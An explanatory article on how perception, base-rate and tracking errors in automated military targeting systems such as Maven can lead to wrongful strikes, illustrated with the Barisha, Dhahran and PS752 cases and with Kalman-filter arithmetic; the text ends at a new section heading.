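# How perception errors lead to wrongful strikes in automated targeting, and what confidence and out-of-distribution checks can do

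## What happens between a sensor reading and a strike?

Automated targeting uses software to find and identify objects in sensor data, and either propose them as targets or attack them. The targeting chain runs from sensing through detection, tracking, fusion and recommendation to authorisation and the use of force. Soldiers often call it the "kill chain", a term that the Ministry of Defence of Ukraine's *What is the kill chain* uses for everything from detection to the assessment of the outcome. A perception error is a mistake about what is there, such as taking a farm lorry for a missile launcher or a friendly aircraft for a hostile one. If nobody catches the mistake, the chain ends in an attack on people who were not the intended target.

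Such mistakes predate AI. In *Beyond Targeting*, a study of AI in military planning, Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco (2026) recall NATO's 1999 bombing of the Chinese embassy in Belgrade and the 2015 American airstrike on a hospital in Kunduz, Afghanistan. Software changes the pace of the work and how much of it is done before a person reviews it.

### The chain, stage by stage

Suppose a drone is filming a country road at dusk when a lorry with a covered load drives into view.

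The camera turns light into frames, each with a time and a position. It does not record anything outside the frame, under a roof or too small for it to resolve. If one pixel covers half a metre of ground, an eight-metre lorry is sixteen pixels long and a person beside it fills about one. No later stage can determine from that pixel whether the person is carrying a rifle or a spade.

Next, a detector scores regions of each frame for their resemblance to things in its training data and passes on those that score above a threshold. Strictly, a detection means only that something of interest is present, not what it is or whose it is. In practice, the same software usually also attaches a label and a confidence score, which people often read as the probability that the label is right. If the lorry scores 0.55 as a military vehicle, 0.40 as a civilian one and 0.05 as something else, a common design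 passes on only the "military vehicle" label and its 0.55. Later stages don't receive the 0.40 or any region that scored below the threshold.

So much is thrown away because no staff could watch it all. By 2019, American drones in the Middle East had gathered more than four million hours of video, according to *AI in Military Decision Support Systems* (Nadibaidze, Bode and Zhang, 2024). That is over 450 years of footage.

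The tracker works out which boxes from successive frames belong to the same object. It outputs a track, which is a series of sensor reports that the system attributes to one object over time. It also outputs a state estimate, which is the system's best account of where the object is, how it moves and what it is, with a stated uncertainty. If the lorry passes behind a barn and a lorry comes out forty seconds later, the tracker either continues the old track or starts a new one, and it generally does not keep the option it rejected. If two lorries were behind the barn, the tracker may have given the first one's label to the second.

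Fusion combines the track with records and reports from other sensors, such as radar, intercepted calls, satellite images and database entries, into one estimate, often shown as a single symbol on a map. This estimate tends to leave out disagreements between sources. It may also leave out details about their origin, such as how old each record is or whether two reports came from the same informant.

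At the recommendation stage, software compares the fused picture with the commander's priorities. *AI Decision Support Systems*, by Rosen and Anderson-Samways, gives a hypothetical example. Analysts ask the system for targets in an area. It combines intercepted enemy communications, satellite images of concealed vehicles and social media posts from nearby civilians, and returns a ranked list with confidence levels, sources and an estimate of harm to civilians. An analyst picks an entry and asks for ways to strike it. When new intelligence indicates that the target is about to move, the analyst asks for a plan that uses only the aircraft already on station, and gets one with a bigger blast radius and a new harm estimate. Lower-ranked objects and plans get little or no attention, and the system retains evidence against a target only if its designers built it to do so.

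Authorisation is the human decision that permits force against a particular target. The person receives a file or a screen and passes on an order with a place, a weapon and a time. The order doesn't convey any remaining doubt, so a target that was probably military and one that was almost certainly military produce the same kind of order. The crew that carries it out may have only the coordinates and a description, and no way of knowing that the system scored that description at 0.55 and an alternative at 0.40.

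Armed forces treat this chain as part of a longer targeting cycle. In *Autonomous Weapon Systems and AI-Enabled Decision Support Systems in Military Targeting*, Blanchard and Bruun (2025) condense several published doctrines into four phases: setting objectives, identifying targets and choosing the means of attack, executing the mission, and assessing the result. They add that the phases overlap and loop back, so a decision to use force in the third phase can originate in the first or second.

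### Two time scales

An air-defence crew works from live tracks. A missile flying at 300 metres a second covers thirty kilometres in a hundred seconds, and in that time the crew has to decide what the track is and whether to fire, with no chance to request a new satellite image. This is why the American Patriot and Aegis systems, which date from the 1980s, can engage incoming missiles and aircraft automatically when their operators switch that function on, as Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco note. The characteristic error is misidentifying a real object in the air, as when the cruiser USS Gettysburg shot down an American fighter jet over the Red Sea in December 2024.

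A depot or a headquarters building stays where it is, and the file on it can grow over months or years out of imagery, reports and database entries. When a commander wants it struck, the file enters a timetable. For American air power this is the joint air tasking cycle, which Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco lay out hour by hour:

| Hours before the day of execution | Work |
| --- | --- |
| 72–60 | Turn the commander's guidance into objectives |
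| 60–36 | Develop, nominate and rank targets |
| 48–18 | Match targets to weapons, aircraft, crews and tankers |
| 18–12 | Write and send out the detailed orders |

One cycle routinely covers hundreds of targets. The target list locks 36 hours before execution, so it is at least a day and a half old when the first aircraft take off, and the intelligence behind it is older still. The danger on this time scale is stale data, meaning information that was once right but may no longer describe the object. Planners have kept much of the list in spreadsheets and slides, with different versions at different headquarters, which can make this worse. If one headquarters moves a site to the no-strike list while another works from an old copy, the site can still be bombed. *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026) describes press accounts that blame outdated intelligence, among other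 failings, for the strike on a girls' school in the Iranian city of Minab on 28 February 2026.

Dynamic targeting, the American military's term for handling targets that turn up outside the plan, falls between the two. A small number of aircraft are kept on alert for it. It can involve both little time and little information about the target.

A safeguard in air defence has to run within seconds on the data already at hand, while a planned strike leaves hours to take a new photograph or telephone someone who knows the street. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco want AI tools to shorten the 72 hours, and they see gains in doing so, including fewer mix-ups between versions of a list. They also identify the risk that commanders will come under pressure to cut the time and the people involved in the decision. If that happens, planned strikes will become more like air defence, with less time for checks,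 even though no incoming missile requires the hurry.

### Advising and firing

A decision support system is software that analyses data and proposes targets or actions to a person who decides. An autonomous weapon system, in Blanchard and Bruun's definition, identifies, selects and attacks targets without human intervention once someone has activated it. An operator may supervise the weapon and be able to override it, but it does not need the operator's input to function. If the weapon's software classifies a civilian as a combatant, an attack follows unless something stops it, whereas the same error in a decision support system causes no harm until a person accepts the output and acts on it.

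In manual mode, a Patriot operator decides whether to engage a target, but in "auto-fire" mode the same system engages the selected target itself. David Deptula, a retired Air Force general, told Task & Purpose that the critical distinction is between AI that supports the kill chain and AI that controls it.

Decision support systems do differ from autonomous weapons, but their advice has more influence than that distinction suggests. Someone who picks from a ranked list of twenty targets has not looked at the thousands of objects the software left out, and did not choose the evidence used to select those twenty. Rosen and Anderson-Samways write that such systems "structure the decision space before the human enters it". Most of the evidence the reviewer sees also comes from the system being checked. If the tracker swapped two lorries behind a barn, the screen shows one continuous track, so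 even a careful look at it will not reveal the error. Nadibaidze and colleagues warn that having a human "in the loop" does not guarantee the quality of that human's involvement. American policy has lagged on this problem. The Pentagon's Directive 3000.09, its main rule on lethal autonomy, covers autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons but, as Rosen and Anderson-Samways point out, not decision support systems.

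### The Maven Smart System

The best-documented decision support system of this kind is Project Maven, which the Pentagon set up in 2017 to run computer vision, software that recognises objects in images, over drone video. The military began using its algorithms in the campaigns in Iraq and Syria that December, according to *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026), an investigation for the monitoring group Airwars that draws on Katrina Manson's book about the project. Google worked on Maven until 2018, when its employees protested and the company let the contract lapse. Palantir, a data-analysis company, then took a leading role.

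Shabibi retells an early case from the 2019 raid on the Islamic State leader Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi in the Syrian village of Barisha. Maven's software detected a vehicle that human observers had missed, and the ground commander called in an attack. Two men died and a third, Barakat, lost an arm. By his account, they were farm labourers on their way home from an olive press. The US military rejected his claim and has not released the results of a second review. If Barakat is right, the software correctly detected a vehicle, but people misjudged who was inside. The commander might not have ordered the attack without that detection.

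The Maven Smart System, a display that grew out of this work, combines satellite images, drone video, infrared sensors, location data and other feeds on one map. Yellow boxes mark potential targets and blue boxes mark no-strike zones, according to Nadibaidze and colleagues. Once a human approves a target, the system can send the target data and the fire order straight to an artillery unit. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco report that in 2022 the Army's XVIII Airborne Corps used the system to do targeting work with 20 people that had required about 2,000 in Iraq in 2003.

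The Maven Smart System grew from about 50,000 users in January 2026 to over 100,000 by September, according to a Pentagon official quoted in *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System* (Harper, 2026). The Pentagon's AI chief told Croxton (2026), in *Maven is becoming the Pentagon's everything app*, that it has replaced "six, eight, ten" older systems. In October, the Marine Corps was widening access across the service, according to *Marine Corps moves to expand Maven Smart System account access* (Vincent, 2026).

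The war that the United States and Israel began against Iran on 28 February 2026 shows this scale in practice. American forces struck about 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours and more than 2,000 within the first week, according to Bloomberg's *US Military Relying on AI as Tool to Speed Iran Operations* (2026). By 25 March the count had passed 10,000, according to Iran International's *US hit over 10,000 targets in Iran, CENTCOM commander says* (2026). O'Connor says it reached 13,000 at the one-month mark, while the Pentagon's AI chief, in Harper's report, gives 38 days. The 38-day figure fits better, because the one-month date would require some 3,000 more targets in about three days, which would match the pace of the opening day late in the campaign.

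Over 38 days, 13,000 targets come to about 340 a day. That rate does not show how long anyone spent on each file, since many of the opening day's targets had probably been on lists for a long time. The public figures also do not show how many targets the software proposed and how many it only helped to process. Admiral Brad Cooper, who commanded the campaign, said in a video covered by DefenseScoop that humans will always make the final decisions, and that AI can reduce processes that take hours or even days to seconds. Steven Feldstein, a former State Department official, told O'Connor that the time operators have for review is "exceedingly small". Humans can make every final decision and still have very little time to review each one. At this volume even a low error rate matters. If, for illustration, one target in a hundred were wrong, 13,000 strikes would include 130 wrongful ones.

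### Why the check must come before release

A wrong label on a map does no damage until a weapon strikes because of it, and an analyst can fully correct it before then. After the strike, correcting the label changes only the record. Assessing the strike can still prevent the next error, but it comes too late for the people who were hit. In practice, a warning can prevent a wrongful strike only if it arrives before the weapon is released.

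Because a strike cannot be undone, a rough rule is that doubt about a planned strike should ordinarily delay it. Postponing a strike on a depot usually means hitting it a day later, whereas striking a building that has become a clinic kills people. In air defence the rule cannot simply be to wait, because the harm from holding fire against a real missile may be just as irreversible.

A classifier's confidence score could warn of an error in time, but only if it is calibrated, meaning that the stated confidence matches how often the classifier is right. When a calibrated model labels objects with a confidence of 0.9, nine in ten of those labels are correct. If only six in ten are correct, people who rely on the score will trust the labels too much. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco call the confidence estimates of current classifiers "often dubious" because the classifiers can assign high confidence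 to a wrong answer.

One common cause of perception errors is an out-of-distribution input, which comes from conditions or classes that the training data did not represent. *Not Oracles of the Battlefield* (Probasco, Burtell and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a model that learns to find flooded buildings in overhead images of Houston and is then used in Germany or Russia, where the landscape looks different. The model will still produce an answer. An out-of-distribution check tries to flag that the answer is based on an input unlike the training data.

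A flag should lead to either abstention or an evidence request. In abstention, the system gives no recommendation because its uncertainty is too great, so the lorry at 0.55 never appears on the ranked list. An evidence request requires a specified further observation or record check before the case may proceed. For the lorry, that might be a second pass at higher resolution to see what is under the cover. For a building, it might be an image from this week and a search of the local register of schools.

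## How many of a detector's alerts are wrong?

A detector that searches for missile launchers can miss a launcher or raise a false alarm over something else, such as a crane lorry. Engineers usually state the hit rate, which is the share of launchers that the detector flags, and the false-alarm rate, which is the share of non-launchers that it flags. An officer looking at an alert needs to know the share of alerts that are right, which can be far lower than the hit rate.

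A detector raises an alert when an object's score exceeds a chosen decision threshold. Lowering the threshold catches more launchers but also flags more crane lorries. The receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve plots the hit rate against the false-alarm rate at every possible threshold. Changing the threshold only moves the detector along this curve, so reducing missed launchers increases false alarms, and vice versa. Reducing both errors at once requires a better model or better images.

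### Ten thousand vehicles

Suppose drones film 10,000 vehicles in one province, and 100 of them are launchers. The detector flags 90% of the launchers and 5% of the other vehicles.

| | Launchers | Other vehicles | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Flagged | 90 | 495 | 585 |
| Not flagged | 10 | 9,405 | 9,415 |
| Total | 100 | 9,900 | 10,000 |

Only 90 of the 585 alerts (15.4%) are right, because the 5% false alarm rate applies to 9,900 vehicles and the 90% detection rate applies to only 100. The detector is still right about 9,495 of the 10,000 vehicles, so its maker could truthfully advertise it as 95% accurate, although a program that never flagged anything would be 99% accurate.

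Bayes' rule, the formula for updating a probability on new evidence, gives the same result. It is easiest to use with odds:

odds after the alert = odds before the alert × likelihood ratio

Before an alert, the odds that a vehicle is a launcher are 1:99. An alert is 0.90 / 0.05 = 18 times as likely for a launcher as for another vehicle. Multiplying the odds by this likelihood ratio gives 18:99, or 2:11, which is a probability of 2/13, or 15.4%. The alert raises the chance that the vehicle is a launcher from 1% to about 15%, which is a good reason to look more closely but nowhere near enough to justify firing.

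The 18 describes the detector. The 1:99 comes from the base rate, the share of real targets among all the objects examined, and that depends on where the detector is looking. With the same detector throughout:

| Base rate | Odds before | Odds after an alert | Share of alerts that are right |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 in 2 | 1:1 | 18:1 | 94.7% |
| 1 in 10 | 1:9 | 2:1 | 66.7% |
| 1 in 100 | 1:99 | 2:11 | 15.4% |
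| 1 in 1,000 | 1:999 | 2:111 | 1.8% |

If an engineer tests the detector on a set of pictures, half of which show launchers, about 95% of its alerts will be right. Over the province, 15% of its alerts will be right, even if every picture is as clear as those in the test.

The base rate also falls during a campaign as strikes destroy launchers. If 80 of the 100 launchers are destroyed, the detector flags 18 of the remaining 20 and the same 495 other vehicles, so only 3.5% of its alerts are right. The software gives no warning of this change to a crew that learned to trust the alerts in the first week. In practice, nobody knows the base rate. If analysts can say only that the province holds between 20 and 300 launchers, the share of right alerts could be anywhere from about 3% to 36%.

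American planners already reason this way about the sea. In *Inside the Pentagon's AI War Machine* (Bateman and Manson, 2026), Katrina Manson, author of a book on Project Maven, relays an argument she heard about a war in the Pacific: once commercial ships have had time to leave an area, nearly everything still there is hostile, so an algorithm that detects only that something is present may be good enough. The arithmetic is sound as long as the water really is clear, but a high base rate does not protect a friendly ship or a fishing boat that never received the warning. In a city, the assumption that nearly everything present is hostile is wrong from the start.

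### Choosing the threshold

Raising the threshold reduces false alerts, but the detector then misses more real targets. The rates below for the same 10,000 vehicles are invented, but their pattern is typical of a ROC curve.

| Hit rate | False-alarm rate | Right alerts | Wrong alerts | Share right |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 98% | 20% | 98 | 1,980 | 4.7% |
| 90% | 5% | 90 | 495 | 15.4% |
| 60% | 0.5% | 60 | about 50 | 55% |
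| 30% | 0.05% | 30 | about 5 | 86% |

For nine in ten alerts to be right while the detector still catches 90 launchers, it could raise at most ten false alarms among 9,900 vehicles. That is a false-alarm rate of about 0.1%, a fiftieth of the original.

The right threshold depends on what an alert leads to. If it only sends a second drone to look, 495 false alarms waste fuel and time. If it puts a vehicle on a strike list, each false alarm may kill people. The threshold should be low for software that looks for civilians near a target, because there a miss is the dangerous error. Manson described such a case in an interview carried by Texas Public Radio (2026). American forces were about to launch a strike that would have hit a farmer crossing a field. They called it off in time, but people had taken about 40 seconds to notice the farmer, whom the software had detected very quickly.

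### Object, type and lawful target

The example assumes that every launcher is a lawful target, so it understates how many alerts are wrong. Even when the detector finds a real object and the classifier identifies its type correctly, whether it is lawful to attack depends on other facts, such as whose it is, what they are using it for and who is nearby. A launcher may be a burnt-out wreck or belong to an ally, and an ordinary lorry may be a lawful target if it is full of rockets.

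CSET's *Building the Tech Coalition*, a Georgetown University study of how the Army's XVIII Airborne Corps developed its use of Maven, lists "filtering down to the lawful valid targets" as a separate step after locating targets. The gap between a detector's label and lawful status is even wider for people, because the law of armed conflict protects civilians except while they take a direct part in hostilities. That exception depends on conduct, which a label such as "adult male" or "van" does not capture. We therefore can't infer the likelihood ratio for "lawful target", which nobody has measured, from the ratio of 18 for "launcher".

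### Where the errors come from

Some errors come from the image itself. At half a metre per pixel, a launcher with its tube lowered and a lorry carrying drainpipes may produce nearly the same sixteen-pixel blur. A launcher's tube and supports are visible from the side, but from directly overhead it can look like a plain rectangle. Weather changes how both the object and its background look. Manson told Texas Public Radio that an early Maven model mistook a cloud for a bus. In *Project Maven and the Age of AI Warfare* (Hendrix, 2026), she adds that spray on the lens of a drone boat could make an algorithm lose the ship it was following.

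The enemy causes some errors on purpose. Netting and foliage mostly produce misses, and decoys produce false alarms. Parking launchers among farm lorries makes more of the detector's alerts wrong, because it lowers the base rate in that spot and adds look-alikes.

Video gives a detector more chances to make errors. Manson told Hendrix that Maven's first algorithms assessed each frame separately, so the marks on the screen flickered on and off. The algorithms also picked up everything, and the analysts quickly stopped using them. If an ordinary lorry had an independent 5% chance of a false alarm in each frame, then at 30 frames a second it would be falsely flagged at least once in 79% of seconds. The true figure would be lower, because successive frames look alike and real errors cluster. But false-alarm rates per frame and per vehicle are very different quantities, so a published rate is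 hard to interpret without knowing which it is.

Other errors come from training. A model learns whatever separates the classes in its training pictures, and that can include the background. *Point, click, destroy*, a review of Manson's book, reports that models with a 70% success rate in Afghanistan, where people stood out against dusty yellow ground, fell to 30% in the Philippines, where the background was thick green jungle. The algorithms also had trouble recognizing Russian tanks whose turrets had been blown off. Manson told Bateman that the models were not ready for snow or tanks when Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022, and that the Americans gathered new satellite images and had contractors retrain the algorithms overnight. Such retraining works, but only after someone has noticed the failure. Training one algorithm might take 10,000 accurately labelled images, according to the same review.

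Most classifiers also work from a closed list of classes. A typical one divides 100% probability among the types on its list, so if the list is "launcher, tank, lorry, car", it has to label a well-drilling rig as one of those four. It may well label the rig a launcher, because the rig has a long mast folded over a lorry chassis. Adding an "other" class helps with the kinds of object that the developers included in it.

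### Published accuracy figures

Militaries publish few accuracy figures, and those that exist are old. In Maven's first field trial, in the Middle East in December 2017, the software correctly identified people, cars and types of building about 60% of the time. After just over a week and a handful of updates, it reached about 80%, according to Defense One (2017). The algorithms arrived in Somalia that same month, and more than half of their early detections there were wrong, according to Manson's book, as reported in *How the U.S. Military Learned to Embrace AI Warfare* (Kraus, 2026). Yet in one live raid there, an algorithm detected a person hiding in bushes whom none of the human screeners had seen. A detector that is wrong most of the time can still be useful if people treat its alerts as places to look.

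In 2021 Major General Daniel Simpson described an experimental Air Force target-recognition program. *This Air Force Targeting AI Thought It Had a 90% Success Rate* reports that the program's real success rate was closer to 25% after changes to the sensor's angle and the number of missiles it was looking for. According to Air Force Times, Simpson attributed the poor performance to training on the wrong data.

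*U.S. Deploys AI-Assisted Targeting*, a summary of Bloomberg's reporting, gives the best-known comparison with people, from 2024. Maven made correct identifications about 60% of the time in tests, compared with 84% for human analysts with the XVIII Airborne Corps. Maven's training data emphasised deserts, and it did worse elsewhere. Airwars reports that accuracy can fall below 30% even in desert terrain like western Iraq, where weather can change the landscape abruptly, and lists snow, dense foliage and decoys as further obstacles.

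Of these figures, only the one from Somalia is the share of alerts that were wrong. "Correct 60% of the time" might be a hit rate, the share of detected objects that the software labeled correctly, or something else. The example detector, with a hit rate of 90% and an overall accuracy of 95%, would do as badly as the Somalia models wherever fewer than one vehicle in 19 was a launcher.

The 84% figure for human analysts also needs care. Human accuracy depends heavily on who does the task and how, according to *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021), a machine-learning textbook. Three experiments with the same set of handwritten digits put the human error rate at 2.5%, 1.51% and 2.37%. On ImageNet, a standard set of photographs, the usual figure for human error was 5.1%, but a more careful study found that only models from 2020 matched the strongest human labeller. The analysts' 84% may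 likewise depend on how tired they were and how long they had for each image, and the gap with Maven would change with it.

No newer measured figure for Maven seems to be public. Kraus notes that the programme has been exempt from freedom-of-information requests for years. Its developers have had more than two years since the 2024 comparison to improve the models, which may now be much better. But many alerts could still be wrong, because launchers are rare among the vehicles scanned. Suppose a new detector catches 99% of the launchers in the province and flags only 0.5% of other vehicles, a tenth of the old rate. It raises 99 right alerts and about 50 wrong ones, so about one alert in three is wrong.

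### The Barisha strike

Shabibi writes that most American surveillance during the Barisha raid was trained on al-Baghdadi's compound, which is how people could miss the van that Maven correctly detected on a nearby road. The strike on the van killed Khaled Mustafa Qurmo and Khaled Abdel Majid Qurmo, who were cousins and friends of Barakat, the survivor. Maven's part in the episode became public only this year, through Manson's book, and it is unclear how much weight the ground commander gave the detection.

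NPR's *Pentagon files reveal flaws in U.S. claims about Syrian casualties* (2023) reconstructs the next minute or so, which is better documented because NPR sued for the Pentagon's file. At 11:26 p.m. troops saw the van approach an intersection where American forces had engaged combatants moments before. It turned towards the compound, with ground troops 344 metres ahead, and drove 165 metres without anyone trying to ward it off. At 11:27 an aircraft fired warning shots about 15 metres in front of it. Even at 15 miles an hour, the driver had only two or three seconds to react on an unlit road. The van kept moving, and the Americans struck it, then fired again when the men fled.

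The men's failure to heed the warning, which the military cites as a sign of hostile intent, is weak evidence of it. Suppose that 99% of attackers would still be moving three seconds after the shots, and that 90% of farm workers would be too, because they had no time to understand and brake. The likelihood ratio is then 1.1, so failing to stop barely raises the odds that the men were attackers. With thirty seconds to react, most civilians would have stopped, and driving on would have been stronger evidence of hostile intent. Running from a wrecked van is similarly weak evidence, since anyone would run. Marc Garlasco, a former Pentagon official, said in NPR's *Syrians Say U.S. Helicopter Fire Killed Civilians During The Raid On Baghdadi* (2019) that the second attack fitted an American practice of targeting people who seem to be enemies fleeing a strike.

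Maven's detection also gave no evidence of whether the van was hostile. A vehicle detector responds the same way to a militant's van and a farm worker's van, so its likelihood ratio for "hostile" is 1. The only remaining evidence was the fighting at the intersection, which made a hostile vehicle more likely than on an ordinary night, but the road through Barisha was also Barakat's shortest way home.

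Later evidence did not strengthen the military's case. A pilot thought secondary explosions meant the van was carrying weapons, but the Pentagon reported that it could not determine what had exploded. An official withdrew the early claim that the van had fired on helicopters. An analyst recommended an annex with any intelligence that the men were combatants, but Central Command found no record of one. The Zomia Center, a group that advocates for civilian victims of military strikes, has receipts showing that Barakat was taking olives to a press in the days before the strike. Larry Lewis, who has advised the US government on reducing civilian casualties, calls the strike a case of misidentification. The public evidence does not prove who the three men were, but it fits Barakat's account better than the military's.

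The military's 14-page review nevertheless concluded that the raid had harmed no civilians, citing photographs of the scene that lacked metadata, the embedded record of time and place. Just Security's *Baghdadi Raid Documents Suggest New US Standards for Assessing Civilian Harm* reports that Airwars had found no demand for metadata in some 1,300 earlier reviews. Because the official record lists Barisha as a strike on combatants, an error rate calculated from such records would count it as a success.

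## How do errors in position, movement and identity build up?

A tracker estimates an object's state from many frames, so random errors in single frames largely cancel out. Errors that repeat in every frame, or that assign good data to the wrong object, are more dangerous because the tracker's own figures can look normal throughout.

### One step of a Kalman filter

Many trackers use some form of the Kalman filter, which Rudolf Kalman published in 1960. The filter keeps a best estimate and a variance for each quantity. The variance is the square of the standard deviation, which is the typical size of the error. The filter predicts the next measurement, compares the prediction with the sensor's reading, and corrects the estimate.

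Suppose the tracker places the lorry 1,000 metres past a crossroads, with a standard deviation of 6 metres, and estimates its speed at 15 metres a second. The next usable frame comes four seconds later. In that time the driver may have sped up or slowed down, which adds an error of about 8 metres. The new camera reading puts the lorry at 1,070 metres, with a standard deviation of 5 metres.

| Step | Equation | For the lorry |
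| --- | --- | --- |
| Predict the position | x⁻ = x + vt | 1,000 + 15 × 4 = 1,060 m |
| Predict the variance | P⁻ = P + Q | 36 + 64 = 100 |
| Compare | y = z − x⁻ | 1,070 − 1,060 = 10 m |
| Set the gain | K = P⁻ / (P⁻ + R) | 100 / (100 + 25) = 0.8 |
| Correct the position | x = x⁻ + Ky | 1,060 + 0.8 × 10 = 1,068 m |
| Correct the variance | P = (1 − K)P⁻ | 0.2 × 100 = 20 |

Here x is the position, v the speed, t the time between frames and z the measurement. P is the variance of the estimate, Q the variance that unpredictable driving adds and R the variance of the camera's readings. The raised minus sign marks a predicted value.

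The gain K sets how far the estimate moves from the prediction towards the measurement. The prediction had a standard deviation of 10 metres and the camera 5, so K is 0.8 and the filter moves the estimate four-fifths of the way. The corrected estimate has a standard deviation of √20, or about 4.5 metres, which is better than the prediction or the camera alone. If the camera's standard deviation were 20 metres, K would be 0.2 and the estimate would move only 2 metres. A full tracker runs the same steps on position and speed together, with matrices in place of single numbers.

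The filter computes its uncertainty from Q and R, which engineers usually set in advance. The measurement z does not appear in either variance equation, so the filter would give the same 4.5 metres if the camera had put the lorry at 1,700 metres. The stated uncertainty is therefore reliable only if Q and R are realistic and the sensor's errors are random and average zero, as the basic filter assumes.

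### Noise and bias

Random noise changes from one reading to the next, while a bias stays the same. For example, if the drone's camera mount is slightly out of line, every reading might be 30 metres too far along the road.

Suppose the lorry parks and the tracker starts afresh, taking repeated readings with the usual random scatter of 5 metres. The lorry isn't moving, so Q is zero, and each reading adds 1/R to 1/P. After n readings the variance is R/n, and the stated standard deviation is 5/√n metres.

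| Readings | Stated standard deviation | Typical actual error |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 5 m | about 30 m |
| 25 | 1 m | 30 m |
| 100 | 0.5 m | 30 m |

Averaging has removed the noise but not the bias. After 100 readings, the estimate is wrong by 60 times the standard deviation the system reports. If there is a house 30 metres up the road from the lorry, the system places the lorry on the house and reports a standard deviation of half a metre.

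For a moving lorry, the stated uncertainty stops shrinking because each prediction adds some back. With the figures in the worked update, it settles at about 4.4 metres, still far too small to cover the 30-metre bias. The speed estimate remains correct because it comes from differences between positions, so the bias cancels out. An analyst who checks whether the lorry is moving at a believable speed will therefore not detect the bias.

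Engineers can allow for bias that more readings do not reduce, but they need some idea of how large it could be. To measure it, they need an object whose position they already know, such as a surveyed road junction in the same picture. A second sensor helps only if it does not have the same bias.

### The filter's built-in alarm

Engineers can test a filter's assumptions by monitoring the gap y between prediction and measurement. If the assumptions hold, y has a variance of S = P⁻ + R, and the ratio y²/S averages 1 and exceeds 3.84 only about one time in 20. In the worked update the ratio was 10²/125 = 0.8, which is unremarkable. A reading of 1,100 metres would have given 40²/125 = 12.8, which chance alone would produce about once in 3,000 updates. Averaging the ratio over many updates can reveal smaller errors than a single value can. If it averages 2 over 20 updates, which chance alone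 would produce about once in 200 times, engineers should check Q, R and the sensor.

A steady bias does not trigger this alarm. The earlier readings had the same 30-metre error, so the prediction based on them is off by as much as the new measurement, and the gap between them stays small.

A bias that appears suddenly, for example when something knocks the camera mount, does show up, but only briefly. In the lorry's case, the first gap would be about 30 metres, with a ratio of roughly 8. By the next update, the filter would have absorbed most of the shift and the gap would be down to 7 metres, well within the normal scatter, so there may not be a second alarm if nobody acts on the first.

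Slow drift is worse. If the bias grows by one metre per update, the average gap is only 1.3 metres, while the normal spread is about 10 metres. After 100 updates, the lorry's estimated position is 100 metres off, but the ratio of the gap to the spread has hardly changed.

### The clock at Dhahran

On 25 February 1991, during the Gulf War, an Iraqi Scud missile hit an American barracks in Dhahran, Saudi Arabia, and killed 28 soldiers. A Patriot battery protecting the air base there did not fire at it. GAO's *Patriot Missile Defense* (1992), an inquiry by the audit office of the US Congress, traced the failure to how the system's computer handled time.

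The Patriot's radar first searches its whole beam. When it finds an object that looks like a Scud, the computer uses the object's speed and the time of the last detection to predict where a Scud would appear next. It then processes only the returns from a window around that spot, called the range gate. If a return falls inside the gate, the software confirms the object as a Scud.

The clock counted tenths of a second in whole numbers, and the computer converted the count into seconds using 24-bit registers. One tenth has no exact binary form, so the conversion lost just under a ten-millionth of a second per tick. The error grew for as long as the system stayed on.

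| Hours running | Clock error (seconds) | Shift of the range gate (metres) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0.0034 | 7 |
| 8 | 0.0275 | 55 |
| 20 | 0.0687 | 137 |
| 48 | 0.1648 | 330 |
| 100 | 0.3433 | 687 |

The gate's shift is the clock error multiplied by the target's speed, which works out from these figures at about 2,000 metres a second. The designers had expected the Patriot to face aircraft at less than half that speed and to run for only a few hours in one place. At Dhahran it had been running for over 100 hours, and the gate had shifted about five times as far as it takes for the system to stop tracking a Scud.

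When a measurement falls far from the prediction, it may come from a different object, or the prediction may be wrong. The range gate treated all such measurements as coming from a different object, so it discarded the returns that could have exposed the clock error. Here the system failed to fire, but a displaced gate can also pick up an object that the system was not following.

On 11 February, two weeks before the attack, the Army received Israeli data showing that the gate shifted by 20% after eight hours. The shift is proportional to running time, so it would reach the critical 50% at about 20 hours, but GAO found that Army officials had not calculated this limit from the data. They released a software correction on 16 February. Five days later they warned users about "very long run times" without giving a number of hours, because they presumed that nobody would run a battery long enough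 to lose a target. The correction reached Dhahran the day after the attack. Restarting the system, which took 60 to 90 seconds, would have reset the clock.

The Israelis had data because they attached recorders to their Patriots. American commanders had portable recorders too, but left them off because they feared the recorders would shut the system down.

### The radar that was not aligned to north

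On 8 January 2020, Iran's Revolutionary Guards shot down Ukraine International Airlines flight 752 shortly after it left Tehran, killing all 176 people on board. Iran had fired missiles at American forces in Iraq about four hours earlier and expected a counter-attack. According to Iran, the crew of a mobile air-defence unit had failed to realign their system with north after moving it that night. Iran's *Factual Report* put the error at 107 degrees (105 in the later final report) and said it affected the direction of every target the system detected. According to the defence publisher Janes, the crew therefore believed that the airliner was approaching from the south-west, when it had come from the airport to the south-east.

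This is a large, steady bias. At a range of ten kilometres, a rotation of 105 degrees moves an object almost 16 kilometres across the map. If the radar's random error in bearing were half a degree, a filter would estimate the uncertainty at that range as less than 100 metres. The rotation does not change any object's altitude, speed or distance from the radar, and a smooth climb still looks smooth, so the track would have passed a consistency test.

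Comparing the radar's readings with an outside reference, such as an airliner leaving a known runway at a known time, could have revealed the misalignment. The Government of Canada's 2021 forensic study, *The Downing of Ukraine International Airlines Flight 752*, counts nine departures from the same airport that morning before flight 752, four of them after the time Iran says the unit moved. On a misaligned radar, all four would have appeared to come from the wrong direction. Canada's investigators concluded that the unit's commanders very likely missed numerous chances to notice the error.

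That conclusion depends on whether the radar was on when the earlier flights passed. Iran says the unit stayed on standby until five minutes before flight 752 took off. If so, its crew could not have seen those flights. The Government of Canada calls this claim unsubstantiated and finds it more likely that a unit on the highest alert would have been working as soon as it had moved. Only Iran has full access to the evidence and the witnesses, so even the claim that the radar was misaligned depends largely on Iran's account. But if that account is true, the crew put the system into service among civilian flights without checking its bearings against any known object.

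Janes reports that the crew tried to notify the air-defence coordination centre within 30 seconds of detecting the aircraft, but recordings indicate that the message never arrived. The centre had cleared the flight for take-off, so it might have recognised the error.

### Which lorry is which?

A tracker can have every position right and still confuse two objects. The risk is greatest after a gap in the data, when the tracker's predictions are least reliable.

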